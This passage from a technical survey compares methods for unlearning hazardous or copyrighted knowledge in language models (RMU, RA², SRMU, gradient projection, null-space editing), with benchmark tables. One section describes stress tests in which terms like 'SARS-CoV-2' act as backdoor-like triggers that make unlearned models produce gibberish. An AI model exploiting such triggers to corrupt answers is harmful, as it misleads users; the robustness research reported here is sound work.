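Li and colleagues designed RMU this way. They first draw a vector $u$ with random entries between 0 and 1, scale it to length 1 and keep it for the whole run. On Zephyr-7B, each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run forget text through the first seven layers and measure the squared distance between each token's activation and $c\,u$, where $c$ is 6.5.
2. Run a passage of Wikitext through the original and updated models and measure the squared distance between the two activations of each token.
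3. Add the two distances, with a weight $\lambda$ of 1,200 on the Wikitext term.
4. Update the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, in layers 5, 6 and 7.

If $h_t(\theta)$ is the activation of token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|h_t(\theta) - c\,u\|^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|h_t(\theta) - h_t(\theta_0)\|^2\right]$$

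The direction of $u$ is only partly random because all its entries are positive, so two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge, but Li and colleagues found that the effect came from making the activations longer. Their experiments suggest that later layers process activations of unusual length poorly.

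Unlike gradient ascent, the forget term stops pushing when the activation reaches its target. Suppose a forget token and a retain token have the same activation $h_0$ and no update can separate them. The loss is then lowest at

$$\frac{c\,u + \lambda h_0}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1200$, this is less than a thousandth of the way to the target, so the penalty prevents any forgetting at that point. RMU therefore works only where forget text and retain text have different activations. Li and colleagues collected biology papers and programming text as retain sets closer to the forget text, but RMU worked better with Wikitext. They explain that the closer text retaught the model the knowledge being removed.

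The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after RMU removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three models. The last three columns are MMLU subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | College biology | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 63.7 | 58.1 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 31.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 75.3 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 84.0 |
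| Yi-34B, after | 30.7 | 70.6 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, before | 74.8 | 68.2 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, after | 34.0 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 34.3 | 58.0 |

On Zephyr, SCRUB, which protects the outputs instead, left the biology score at 43.8% and cut the MMLU score to 51.2%. RMU did much better on both. But it reduced Zephyr's virology score to chance, which barely changed the MMLU average. If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, a loss of 26.5 points in one would lower the average by less than half a point.

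### Why ordinary questions miss the damage

Wikitext passages seldom combine everyday questions with terms from virology or hacking, so the retain penalty does not constrain how the model handles a harmless question that contains such a term. The updated layers have learned to send the term's activation to the random target, and that one activation can then spoil the whole answer through attention.

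Peleg and colleagues saw this with ten harmless questions that contained the word "Challenger". The RMU model answered all ten with gibberish when the word was capitalised. They infer that the model had learned a filter on the capitalised word.

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model. They replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget text. Accuracy on these altered questions was 19.0% lower than the original model's after RMU, and 43.3% lower on average after six methods that combine NPO or a related forget loss with an output penalty. RMU also became more fragile as $c$ increased, so a more distant target for forget text reduces accuracy on mixed prompts further.

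The proposed remedy, random noise augmentation, adds a little random noise to the original activations before using them as the retain target, which trains the model to tolerate small disturbances. This recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU and over 80% for two of its variants, with WMDP and ordinary MMLU scores almost unchanged. Too much noise made the results worse. The method's mathematical guarantee is weak, because the derived probability that the noise cancels the trigger's effect on a given token never exceeds one half.

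### Keeping the question fixed and changing its context

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, turned this weakness into three tests. Each one keeps a harmless question and its correct answer fixed while moving the prompt towards the removed subject:

- **Altered option:** "SARS-CoV-2" replaces a wrong answer, as in Dang and colleagues' test.
- **WMDP example first:** a hazardous question with its answer precedes an MMLU question, and only the MMLU answer counts. This adapts the mixed prompts of Jeung and colleagues.
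- **Changed label:** the same question appears once under the label "general biology" and once under "biosecurity risk". One of these questions is about accounting for a company's inventory.

In one paper's comparison, Zephyr scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU questions after RMU, but only 29.4%, close to chance, when a WMDP example preceded the question. With RA², the method proposed in the same paper, it scored 56.6% and 43.0%. The two models score about the same on the usual test of retained knowledge, but differ by almost 14 points when the prompt includes material on the removed subject.

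For example, the RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll when asked what pigment makes plants green. Ling and colleagues then added a note to the prompt saying that it came from a biosecurity risk review and needed no operational instructions. With the note, the RMU model wrote "This is a saaaa", while the RA² model still answered chlorophyll. On a similar question about blood cells, the RA² model was right but repeated parts of words, writing "containtain" and "proteintein".

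### How RA² moves forget activations

RA², short for retain-anchored attraction, changes where the forget activations go. RMU sends them to a place that no ordinary text reaches. RA² draws them towards activations that the model already produces for harmless text, which its later layers can process normally. On Zephyr it works as follows:

1. Collect 5,268 token activations from Wikitext at layer 7 and choose 5,000 of them as anchors, each as far as possible from those already chosen.
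2. Run 100 warm-up steps on retain text alone, moving each anchor towards the retain activations nearest to it.
3. For each forget token, find the three anchors whose directions are closest to its activation and pull the activation towards them.
4. On retain text, hold the activations at layer 8 close to the original model's by a squared distance, with a weight of 260.
5. Update weights in layers 5 to 8, and keep refreshing the anchors from retain text as training goes on.

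For an activation $h$ and its nearest anchors $r_j$, the attraction loss is

$$\sum_j a_j\,\bigl(1-\cos(h, r_j)\bigr)$$

where the weights $a_j$ add up to 1 and favour closer anchors. Suppose the three distances $1-\cos$ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The weights come out at about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the loss at 0.19. The forget activation therefore moves towards something close to the plain average of its neighbours. Presumably it loses the details that set the hazardous text apart from ordinary prose.

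Ling and colleagues support this with a geometric argument. They fit a flat patch through the retain activations near a forget token and let $d$ be the token's distance from it. If a step moves the activation a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to its anchors, and the anchors' average lies within $\delta$ of the patch, the new distance is at most

$$(1-\gamma)\,d + \gamma\,\delta$$

With $d=10$, $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the distance falls to 9.1 or less. A step from the patch towards RMU's random target almost always leaves the patch. The bound assumes that training can move an activation freely, but real updates change weights that many tokens share. The bound also describes the forget token rather than the harmless question around it, so the case for RA² depends on the experiments.

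### How much loss remains

The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent. RMU-LAT combines RMU with adversarial training on the activations.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Altered option | WMDP example first | "Biosecurity risk" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 47.3 | 27.1 | 41.1 |
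| RMU | 28.6 | 26.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 28.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 29.2 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 50.7 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 64.1 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 25.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| RA² | 31.0 | 25.8 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 53.1 |

A WMDP example at the start of the prompt barely affects the original Zephyr, which scores 55.9%. With the same prompt, the score is 26.4 points lower after RMU and 13.7 points lower after RA², so about half of the damage remains. On Qwen3-8B, the losses are 28.5 points with RMU and 22.4 with RA², so nearly four fifths remains. RA² also lowers Qwen's score on ordinary MMLU questions by 6.3 points, compared with 15.6 for RMU.

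The altered option makes the questions slightly easier for the original Zephyr, probably because "SARS-CoV-2" is easy to rule out. The fair baseline is therefore 61.1% rather than 58.1%, and RA² scores 4.2 points below it. RA² beats the original model under the "biosecurity risk" label, but the lead is too small to mean much. It amounts to about two questions, since scores from single runs differ in steps of about 1.6 points, which suggests that the test has only 64 questions.

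The advantage also shrinks when answers are free text. After a WMDP example, RA²'s answers scored 21.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 18.1 for RMU and 27.9 for the original model.

On Zephyr, RA² forgets slightly less than RMU, with an average WMDP score of 29.5% against 27.6%. This difference matters because RA²'s protection weakens as forgetting increases. When Ling and colleagues raised the attraction weight by a third, the WMDP average fell from 30.6% to 28.1%, but accuracy after a WMDP example fell from 44.6% to 32.6%, not far above RMU. Other ways of increasing forgetting reduced this accuracy less. With 2,000 anchors instead of 5,000, the WMDP average was 28.6% and accuracy after a WMDP example was 39.4%.

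A well-tuned version of NPO, which has no anchors, also did better than the main comparison suggests. It scored 45.3% after a WMDP example, higher than RA², with a WMDP average of 29.9% and an MMLU score of 54.2%. Adding the anchors and the layer 8 penalty raised its score after a WMDP example to 49.1% and its MMLU score to 57.3%, with almost the same forgetting. This was the best combination tested, and it still leaves a loss of about seven points. Both components were added at once, so the anchors' contribution can't be separated from the penalty's.

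### Which parts of RA² matter

Ling and colleagues removed or changed the components one at a time on Zephyr:

| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| No attraction | 64.7 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| Repulsion from the anchors | 29.5 | 57.1 | 24.0 |
| No penalty at layer 8 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Penalty weight of 80 instead of 260 | 27.3 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
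| 512 anchors | 29.7 | 56.6 | 37.7 |
| 16 nearest anchors instead of 3 | 29.1 | 56.7 | 37.7 |
| Anchors not refreshed | 41.2 | 57.2 | 49.5 |

The attraction causes all the forgetting, since biology accuracy stays at its original level without it. Pushing activations away from the anchors instead removes the target just as well and gives a slightly higher MMLU score, but accuracy after a WMDP example drops to chance. Choosing between the two versions on WMDP and MMLU scores alone would therefore lead to the worse one.

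They also turned the target direction away from the anchors in steps of 30 degrees. Over the full circle, MMLU stayed between 56.7% and 57.3% and the WMDP average between 27.0% and 30.9%. Accuracy after a WMDP example ranged from 23.5% to 44.6%. It peaked exactly at the anchors and was at least ten points lower 30 degrees to either side. This is strong evidence that the target for forget activations matters, and that ordinary MMLU questions cannot detect its effect.

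The strength of the retain penalty matters about as much as the choice of anchors that the forget activations move towards. Cutting the penalty's weight from 260 to 80, with the same anchors, lowered MMLU scores by only 1.3 points, but by 13.7 points when the questions followed a WMDP example. The larger drop removed nearly all of RA²'s advantage over RMU, so good anchors are not sufficient without a strong penalty on retain text.

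The amount of retain text seems less important, though the evidence is incomplete. When the model was trained for the same number of steps on 25 different Wikitext passages instead of 500, MMLU was still 56.0% and accuracy after a WMDP example rose from 41.8% to 51.8%. Ling and colleagues give no WMDP scores for these runs, so the rise may reflect weaker forgetting.

### Results on MUSE

The results on the Harry Potter books are less favourable to RA². The table gives word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100, in the main comparison:

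| Method | Target knowledge | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| NPO with KL | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 53.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 26.6 | 56.8 |
| RA² | 26.6 | 55.4 |

All three activation methods retained much more knowledge than NPO with a KL penalty for a similar amount of forgetting. But RA² did only about two points better than RMU, and slightly worse than RMU-LAT. RA² lost 11.5 points of retained knowledge, or about a sixth. A second set of RMU results in the same paper has a target score of 47.8 and a retained score of 64.9, so how RMU compares with the other methods depends heavily on how much it forgets.

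On the news articles, RA² left the target score at 49.6, well above the retrained model's 32.3, and lowered the retained-knowledge score from 55.2 to 49.0. NPO with KL removed about as much of the target knowledge, but its retained-knowledge score was 3.6 points lower than RA²'s. RMU preserved nearly all the retained knowledge but barely removed the target. MUSE questions don't include context from the removed material, so they don't test for the fault that RA² addresses.

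### Selective misdirection

RMU pulls all the numbers in an activation towards its random target, including those that harmless text relies on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, scale the target separately for each number. Their method, SRMU, averages the activations over forget text and over retain text. If $v_f$ and $v_r$ are the two averages for one number, its importance in the best-performing version is

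$$\log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r}\right)$$

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. SRMU divides all the importances by the largest and multiplies each by a random sign and a common scale to get the target. If a number averages 3 on forget text and 0.1 on retain text, its importance is 3.43. If it averages 3 on both, the importance is 0.69, so its target is only a fifth as large. The retain term is the same as in RMU.

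With Wikitext as the retain set, SRMU scored 57.1% on MMLU and 27.2% on WMDP, close to RMU's 56.9% and 28.4%. The WMDP gap widened when the retain text came from the same fields as the forget text. SRMU then scored 52.5% on MMLU and 37.7% on WMDP, while RMU scored 51.9% and 44.8%. SRMU therefore forgot more than RMU with about the same loss of general knowledge, but it still lost six points on MMLU, and its WMDP accuracy remained far above chance.

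The importance weights probably account for most of the gain. Replacing the random signs with RMU's positive random entries changed both scores by less than half a point. Removing the weights cut MMLU accuracy to 51.7%, but WMDP accuracy also fell, to 25.0%, so part of the damage came from stronger forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured only WMDP and MMLU accuracy. Ling and colleagues found that methods with equal scores on both can differ by 20 points on harmless questions that mention the removed subject, so it is unclear how well SRMU would do on such questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy on models with 8 and 34 billion parameters, using edits confined to directions that retained activations do not use.

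## Removing harmful directions from the update

The forget loss can outweigh a penalty meant to protect other capabilities. Gradient projection instead edits the forget update before each step, removing the part that would raise the retain loss.

### Subtracting the retain gradient

By the dot-product rule, gradient ascent raises the retain loss when the forget gradient $g_f$ and the retain gradient $g_r$ point in broadly the same direction. Projection subtracts from $g_f$ its component along $g_r$:

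$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The result is at right angles to $g_r$, so the first-order change in the retain loss is zero. A second-order term remains:

$$L_r(\theta+\eta\tilde g_f) - L_r(\theta) \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\tilde g_f^\top H_r\,\tilde g_f$$

where $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain loss. Near a minimum of that loss the term is never negative, so projected steps still do damage. Halving $\eta$ cuts the damage per step to a quarter and doubles the number of steps. The total therefore roughly halves, provided that training recomputes $g_r$ at every step.

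The price is slower forgetting. If the two gradients have cosine $c$, the projected step raises the forget loss by

$$\eta\,g_f\cdot\tilde g_f = \eta\,\|g_f\|^2\,(1-c^2)$$

Plain ascent would raise the forget loss by $\eta\|g_f\|^2$, so the share of progress left after projection is $1-c^2$, which is 64% at a cosine of 0.6 and about 10% at 0.95. Recovering the lost progress at 0.95 means multiplying the projected step by ten. The enlarged step is 3.2 times as long as the plain one and, if the curvature is the same in every direction, does about ten times as much second-order damage. Stretching the projected step only to the length of the plain one gives 31% of the plain step's progress, the most that HAMU's condition for unavoidable loss allows at that length.

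### PCGrad and SAGO

Researchers in multi-task learning introduced this projection in 2020 as PCGrad, to stop tasks that share a network from undoing each other's progress. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to unlearning. The adapted method treats retention as the main task and forgetting as secondary, so it alters only the forget update. It projects separately within each module, and only where the two updates conflict, then adds the ordinary training step on the retain set.

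Sign-align gradient optimisation (SAGO) chooses the update for each weight separately. It uses the forget change when forgetting and retention would move the weight in the same direction, and the retain change when they would move it in opposite directions, so no weight moves against the retain gradient.

Suppose the forget update would change two weights by 1 and −3, and the retain update would change both by 1. The table gives the combined step under each rule and, as a measure of progress, that step's dot product with each update.

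| Rule | Combined step | Progress on retention | Progress on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2 and −2 | 0 | 8 |
| PCGrad | 3 and −1 | 2 | 6 |
| SAGO | 1 and 1 | 2 | −2 |

PCGrad and SAGO both improve retention as much as the retain update alone does. But the SAGO step undoes some forgetting, because most of the forgetting depended on the second weight. To first order, SAGO guarantees only that the update won't harm retention.

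Real steps are less extreme. Xiao and colleagues tracked 100 training steps as Zephyr-7B unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. The combined step's average cosine similarity with the forget update was 0.50 for the plain sum, 0.29 for PCGrad and 0.17 for SAGO. Its average similarity with the retain update was 0.42, 0.52 and 0.57, respectively. They argue that SAGO always follows the retain gradient more closely than PCGrad does, but this fails when the two updates have the same sign on every weight. For example, if the forget update is (3, 1) and the retain update is (1, 3), the cosine similarity with the retain update is 0.60 for the SAGO step and 0.89 for the PCGrad step.

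In the same measurements, $g_f$ and $g_r$ had an average cosine of 0.52 during the PCGrad run, so projection left at most about 73% of the first-order progress on average.

The next table gives the main results in per cent. Every method also trains on the retain set. On RWKU, the task was to make Llama-3-8B forget 50 famous people at once, and the scores measure word overlap with the correct answers. SimNPO is the variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model.

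| Forget loss | Update rule | WMDP biology | MMLU | RWKU, targets | RWKU, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | Plain sum | 24.7 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Gradient ascent | PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| Gradient ascent | SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| NPO | Plain sum | 30.5 | 38.2 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| NPO | PCGrad | 32.9 | 55.4 | 3.0 | 28.4 |
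| NPO | SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 5.4 | 41.7 |
| SimNPO | Plain sum | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| SimNPO | PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| SimNPO | SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

Simply removing the conflict accounts for nearly all the gain on MMLU. PCGrad scores 17 to 30 points higher than the plain sum, and SAGO scores about one point higher than PCGrad. Projecting across the whole network instead of module by module still gave 51.0% with gradient ascent. When the target was cybersecurity, MMLU was between 46.8% and 55.6% with the plain sum and between 58.3% and 59.7% with SAGO. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since Xiao and colleagues kept the retain weight at or below 1 and adjusted it to equalise forgetting, whereas Zhang and colleagues used much larger weights on TOFU.

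On RWKU, which is much harder, SAGO beats PCGrad by 3 to 13 points, but its best neighbour score is still 28 points, or a third, below the original model's. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia passages about 50 other people, while the neighbour questions concern facts linked to the forgotten ones. Projecting against the retain gradient can protect those facts only to the extent that the passages involve the same weights.

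### Protecting several gradients at once

Averaging the retain gradients can also obscure harm to individual examples. Suppose ten retain examples have mutually orthogonal gradients of equal length, five with a cosine of 0.3 to the forget gradient and five with a cosine of −0.3. Their average is orthogonal to the forget gradient, so PCGrad removes nothing, and an ascent step harms the first five examples and helps the other five.

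Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, remove the component of the forget update along every sampled retain gradient. They prove that an update leaves the loss on each of those examples unchanged to first order only if it is at right angles to all of their gradients. In the example above, this protects all ten retain examples but leaves only $1 - 10\times0.3^2$, or 10%, of the forgetting progress. The projected step still lowers the forget loss unless nothing of it is left, and on that basis Zhou and colleagues write that projection does not weaken forgetting. However, the projected step lowers the forget loss more slowly than the original update would.

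Their method, GU, also accounts for how the optimiser changes the projected step. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the change to each weight separately, so a projected step may no longer be at right angles to a protected gradient. For example, the step (1, −1) is at right angles to the gradient (1, 1), but if Adam doubles the second number, the step becomes (1, −2), which is not. GU therefore defines right angles using the optimiser's scaling, which it approximates with one number per weight. It builds the protected directions from a small batch of retain examples.

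Zhou and colleagues added GU to eight forget losses on TOFU. The table shows results for four of them, using a Llama model with three billion weights and a forget set covering 5% of TOFU's authors. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model completes word for word when given the beginning. The original model's extraction strength was 0.89 on the forget set and 0.85 on the retain set, and its utility was 0.67. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own outputs after making the tokens to be forgotten less likely.

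| Forget loss | Forget set, without and with GU | Retain set, without and with GU | Utility, without and with GU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.23, 0.31 | 0.50, 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.15, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.43 |
| SimNPO | 0.25, 0.11 | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.67 |
| UNDIAL | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.32, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.69 |

With GU, SimNPO improved on every measure, and UNDIAL more than doubled its retain score. NPO got slightly worse. Gradient difference improved, but it still lost most of its performance on the retain set, even though GU drew its protected gradients from that set.

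On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, gradient difference scored zero on retained questions both with and without GU. Protection to first order on small batches evidently did not stop the damage from building up. On WMDP, GU preserved one model's general ability much better, but the model also forgot much less. A weighted form of gradient ascent had cut accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 44.5% to 24.6% and left MMLU accuracy at 25.5%, both about chance. With GU, accuracy was 55.0% on MMLU and 38.2% on the cybersecurity questions.

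### Projecting the repair step

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, turn the projection round and use it to protect the forgetting. They split the retain set into adjacent examples, which resemble the forget set, and remote ones. Their method has two stages:

1. Raise the forget loss while holding the loss on the remote examples at its original value. The weight on this constraint rises automatically whenever the remote loss drifts upwards. The adjacent examples play no part yet, and the model usually gets much worse at them.
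2. Train on the adjacent examples to repair the damage. Before each step, remove the components along the forget gradient and the remote gradient, so that the repair changes neither loss to first order.

With plain projection in stage 2, the average forget loss stayed level, but accuracy on the forget set rose from zero to 18.9%. The repair restored the model's accuracy on the forget examples most like the adjacent ones, while the loss on the others rose enough to keep the average level. Suppose four forgotten images each have a loss of 4. If two drop to 0.1 and two rise to 7.9, the average is still 4, but the model now recognises half of the images.

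Cheng and colleagues therefore protect the whole distribution of forget losses. They sort the losses $a_i$ from the end of stage 1 and the current losses $b_i$, and measure the Wasserstein-2 distance between them:

$$W_2 = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

In the example, this distance is 3.9. Stage 2 then projects against the gradient of an equal mix of the average loss and $W_2^2$. If that mix has not changed and every forget example had a loss of at least $m$ after stage 1, accuracy on the forget set is at most $1/(m-\log n)^2$, where $n$ is the number of classes. For 20 classes and $m=6$, the limit is 11%.

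The main test uses CIFAR-100 with its hundred classes merged into 20 groups. The network must stop recognising aquarium fish as fish but still recognise the other four kinds of fish. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen images. SalUn updates only the weights that matter most to the forget set, and DELETE trains the network to match altered versions of its own outputs.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
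|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Two-stage method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

After DELETE, the model could recognise almost no other fish, yet average accuracy over all retained classes fell by only about six points. The two-stage method lost less than two points on other fish. Without the Wasserstein term, it scored 87.0% on them but still recognised 14.3% of aquarium fish. The term therefore improved forgetting but lowered accuracy on other fish by nearly nine points.

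Adjacent data loses more accuracy when it more closely resembles the forget set. In a test on celebrity portraits, the adjacent images differed from the forgotten ones only in the person's apparent age or in whether they wore glasses. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 25.5% on the forget set and from 89.9% to 75.1% on the adjacent set. All the tests used classifiers, including one for toxic text, and the repair step trained directly on labelled adjacent examples. The method also aimed to make the model fail completely on the forget set, rather than match a retrained model.

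### From gradients to activations

The methods so far protect a loss, which can stay level while the computation behind it changes. Null-space projection protects a whole set of activations. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by the weight matrix $W$, then a change $\Delta W$ leaves the output for $x$ exactly as it was when

$$\Delta W\,x = 0$$

If this holds for every retained input, the layer's output for each of them stays the same however large the change is, with no second-order term. The condition is much stricter than projecting against one average gradient, which rules out only a single direction in the space of all the model's weights.

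Real activations vary at least a little in nearly every direction, so a retain set of any size may leave no exact null space. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* works with an approximate one. Its method, UUE, inserts an additional square matrix after the feed-forward part of several middle layers. The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and unlearning edits only this matrix:

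1. Run the retain set through the model and collect the activations at that point as the columns of a matrix $H_R$.
2. Compute the Gram matrix $H_RH_R^\top$ and its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all retained activations along that eigenvector.
3. Keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a threshold $\gamma$, and let $N$ be the projection onto the space they span.
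4. For each forget activation, find a small addition that makes the original answer more likely. The negative of the resulting vector is the target.
5. Calculate the edit $E$ that brings the forget activations closest to their targets, with a penalty on its size, among all edits that satisfy $E = EN$.

The Gram matrix has as many rows as an activation has numbers, whatever the size of the retain set, so the calculation stays manageable. If $H_F$ holds the forget activations and $A_F$ the vectors from step 4 before the change of sign, then step 5 solves

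$$\min_{E=EN}\;\|(I+E)H_F + A_F\|^2 + \lambda\|E\|^2$$

This has an exact solution that needs no further training. The total change to the retained activations satisfies

$$\|E H_R\| \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|E\|$$

because $E$ acts only on directions in which the retained activations have a combined squared size below $\gamma$.

Suppose the retained activations are (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 0.05). The Gram matrix has eigenvalues of 25 and 0.0025, so a threshold of 0.01 allows edits along the second direction only. An edit that moves the forget activation (2, 1) by a distance of 3 moves the third retained activation by 0.15, within the bound of 0.3, and leaves the other two unchanged.

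If the forget activation is (2, 0), however, no permitted edit can move it. The paper acknowledges that forget activations with $NH_F = 0$ stay unchanged, since $EH_F = ENH_F$. No setting of the forget loss can therefore unlearn a target that uses only the directions of retained knowledge.

The effect of the threshold $\gamma$ also depends on the amount of retain text. The Gram matrix sums contributions from every token, so doubling the amount of similar text doubles every eigenvalue and leaves fewer directions below the same $\gamma$.

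### How UUE performs

The table shows results on TOFU for Llama-2-7B with 5% of the authors to forget. Overlap is ROUGE with the correct answers.

| Method | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Retrained reference | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Gradient difference | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
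| UUE | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

UUE forgot more than these baselines and retained at least as much. It still lost nine points on the retain set, and a statistical test distinguished its answers from the retrained model's (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸). On a smaller model, Phi-1.5B, when the task was to forget 1% of the authors, overlap on the retain set fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. Overlap on the forget set fell to 0.32, below the retrained model's 0.44, and some of the answers were incoherent.

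In the Phi-1.5B tests, the exact threshold mattered little. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised overlap on the forget set from 0.318 to 0.332. Raising it to 0.1 did not usefully increase forgetting and lowered retained overlap from 0.923 to 0.908. Removing the projection did much more damage. The choice of layers also had a large effect, since editing layers 1 to 6 instead of 10 to 15 cut retained overlap to 0.67.

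The WMDP results are weaker. On Zephyr-7B, UUE lowered biology accuracy from 64.5% to 37.0% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.5% to 33.8%, both still well above chance. MMLU accuracy, measured mainly on subjects close to the targets, fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. The incomplete forgetting and the MMLU loss are both consistent with the theory. Hazardous and harmless biology probably share many directions, so a projection that protects performance on Wikipedia text can block part of the forgetting. The update can still damage knowledge of harmless biology that the retain text does not cover.

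### A looser threshold

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, instead choose the threshold by measuring forgetting. They argue that a strict null space blocks too much forgetting when the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be retained share directions, so they look for the smallest space in which forgetting still works. They set the forget loss to a very aggressive level and lower the threshold until the overall forgetting score drops below 0.9. They call this point the stability boundary and use a threshold slightly above it, in one case 0.002 for a boundary of 0.001. Another method, CIR, leaves the retain directions alone and removes the components that forget text shares with other text before it computes the update.

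KUDA updates the last feed-forward matrix in four layers and projects the gradient at every training step. Its forget loss turns activations on forget text away from their original direction, and its retain loss holds activations on retain text in place. On Zephyr-7B, KUDA and RMU had similar results, with average WMDP accuracy of 28.0% and 28.4% and MMLU accuracy of 57.1% and 56.9%. On Qwen3-8B, KUDA reduced WMDP accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 35.3% for RMU. It also preserved more of the original 73.0% MMLU accuracy, scoring 68.9% compared with 60.0% for RMU.

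RMU's results vary so much between papers that the gains different papers report over it cannot be compared. After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr's MMLU score is 56.9% in *KUDA*, 50.1% in the biology runs of Xiao and colleagues, and 42.4% in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*.

A more informative test used the same losses but replaced the projection with an ordinary weighted sum. For WMDP, Fang and colleagues' retain set was harmless text from the same fields as the hazardous material, which makes the conflict between forgetting and retaining stronger. The retained score is MMLU accuracy for WMDP and word overlap on retained questions for the Harry Potter books.

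| Test | Losses | Balanced by | Target | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | RMU | Weighted sum | 28.2 | 51.9 |
| WMDP | RMU | Projection | 27.5 | 51.2 |
| WMDP | KUDA | Weighted sum | 28.6 | 52.5 |
| WMDP | KUDA | Projection | 27.4 | 55.5 |
| Books | RMU | Weighted sum | 30.9 | 58.4 |
| Books | RMU | Projection | 34.6 | 53.6 |
| Books | KUDA | Weighted sum | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| Books | KUDA | Projection | 32.5 | 63.1 |

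With KUDA's losses, projection improved retention by three and seven points for about the same forgetting. With RMU's losses, it made no real difference on WMDP and worsened both scores on the books. Fang and colleagues attribute this to RMU's use of the same squared distance for forgetting and retention, which they say makes the gradients conflict more. Another possible reason is that the projection applies to the whole gradient, including the retain term. That term's gradient lies mostly along the directions of retained inputs, which the projection removes, so the retain loss can no longer repair much damage. This would affect RMU because it normally relies on a very strong retain term.

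### Repeated deletion requests

A deployed model may receive successive deletion requests, and each round of unlearning can add to the damage from earlier ones. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) applies null-space projection to this problem. Its method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), protects the earlier forget sets but does not directly protect the retain set. Without this protection, a later update could restore deleted knowledge, or push further along directions that earlier unlearning had already changed and further reduce general ability.

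After each request, COP collects the inputs to every linear layer on the forget set and adds their main directions to a stored basis $V$. For later requests, it replaces each layer's gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde G = G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

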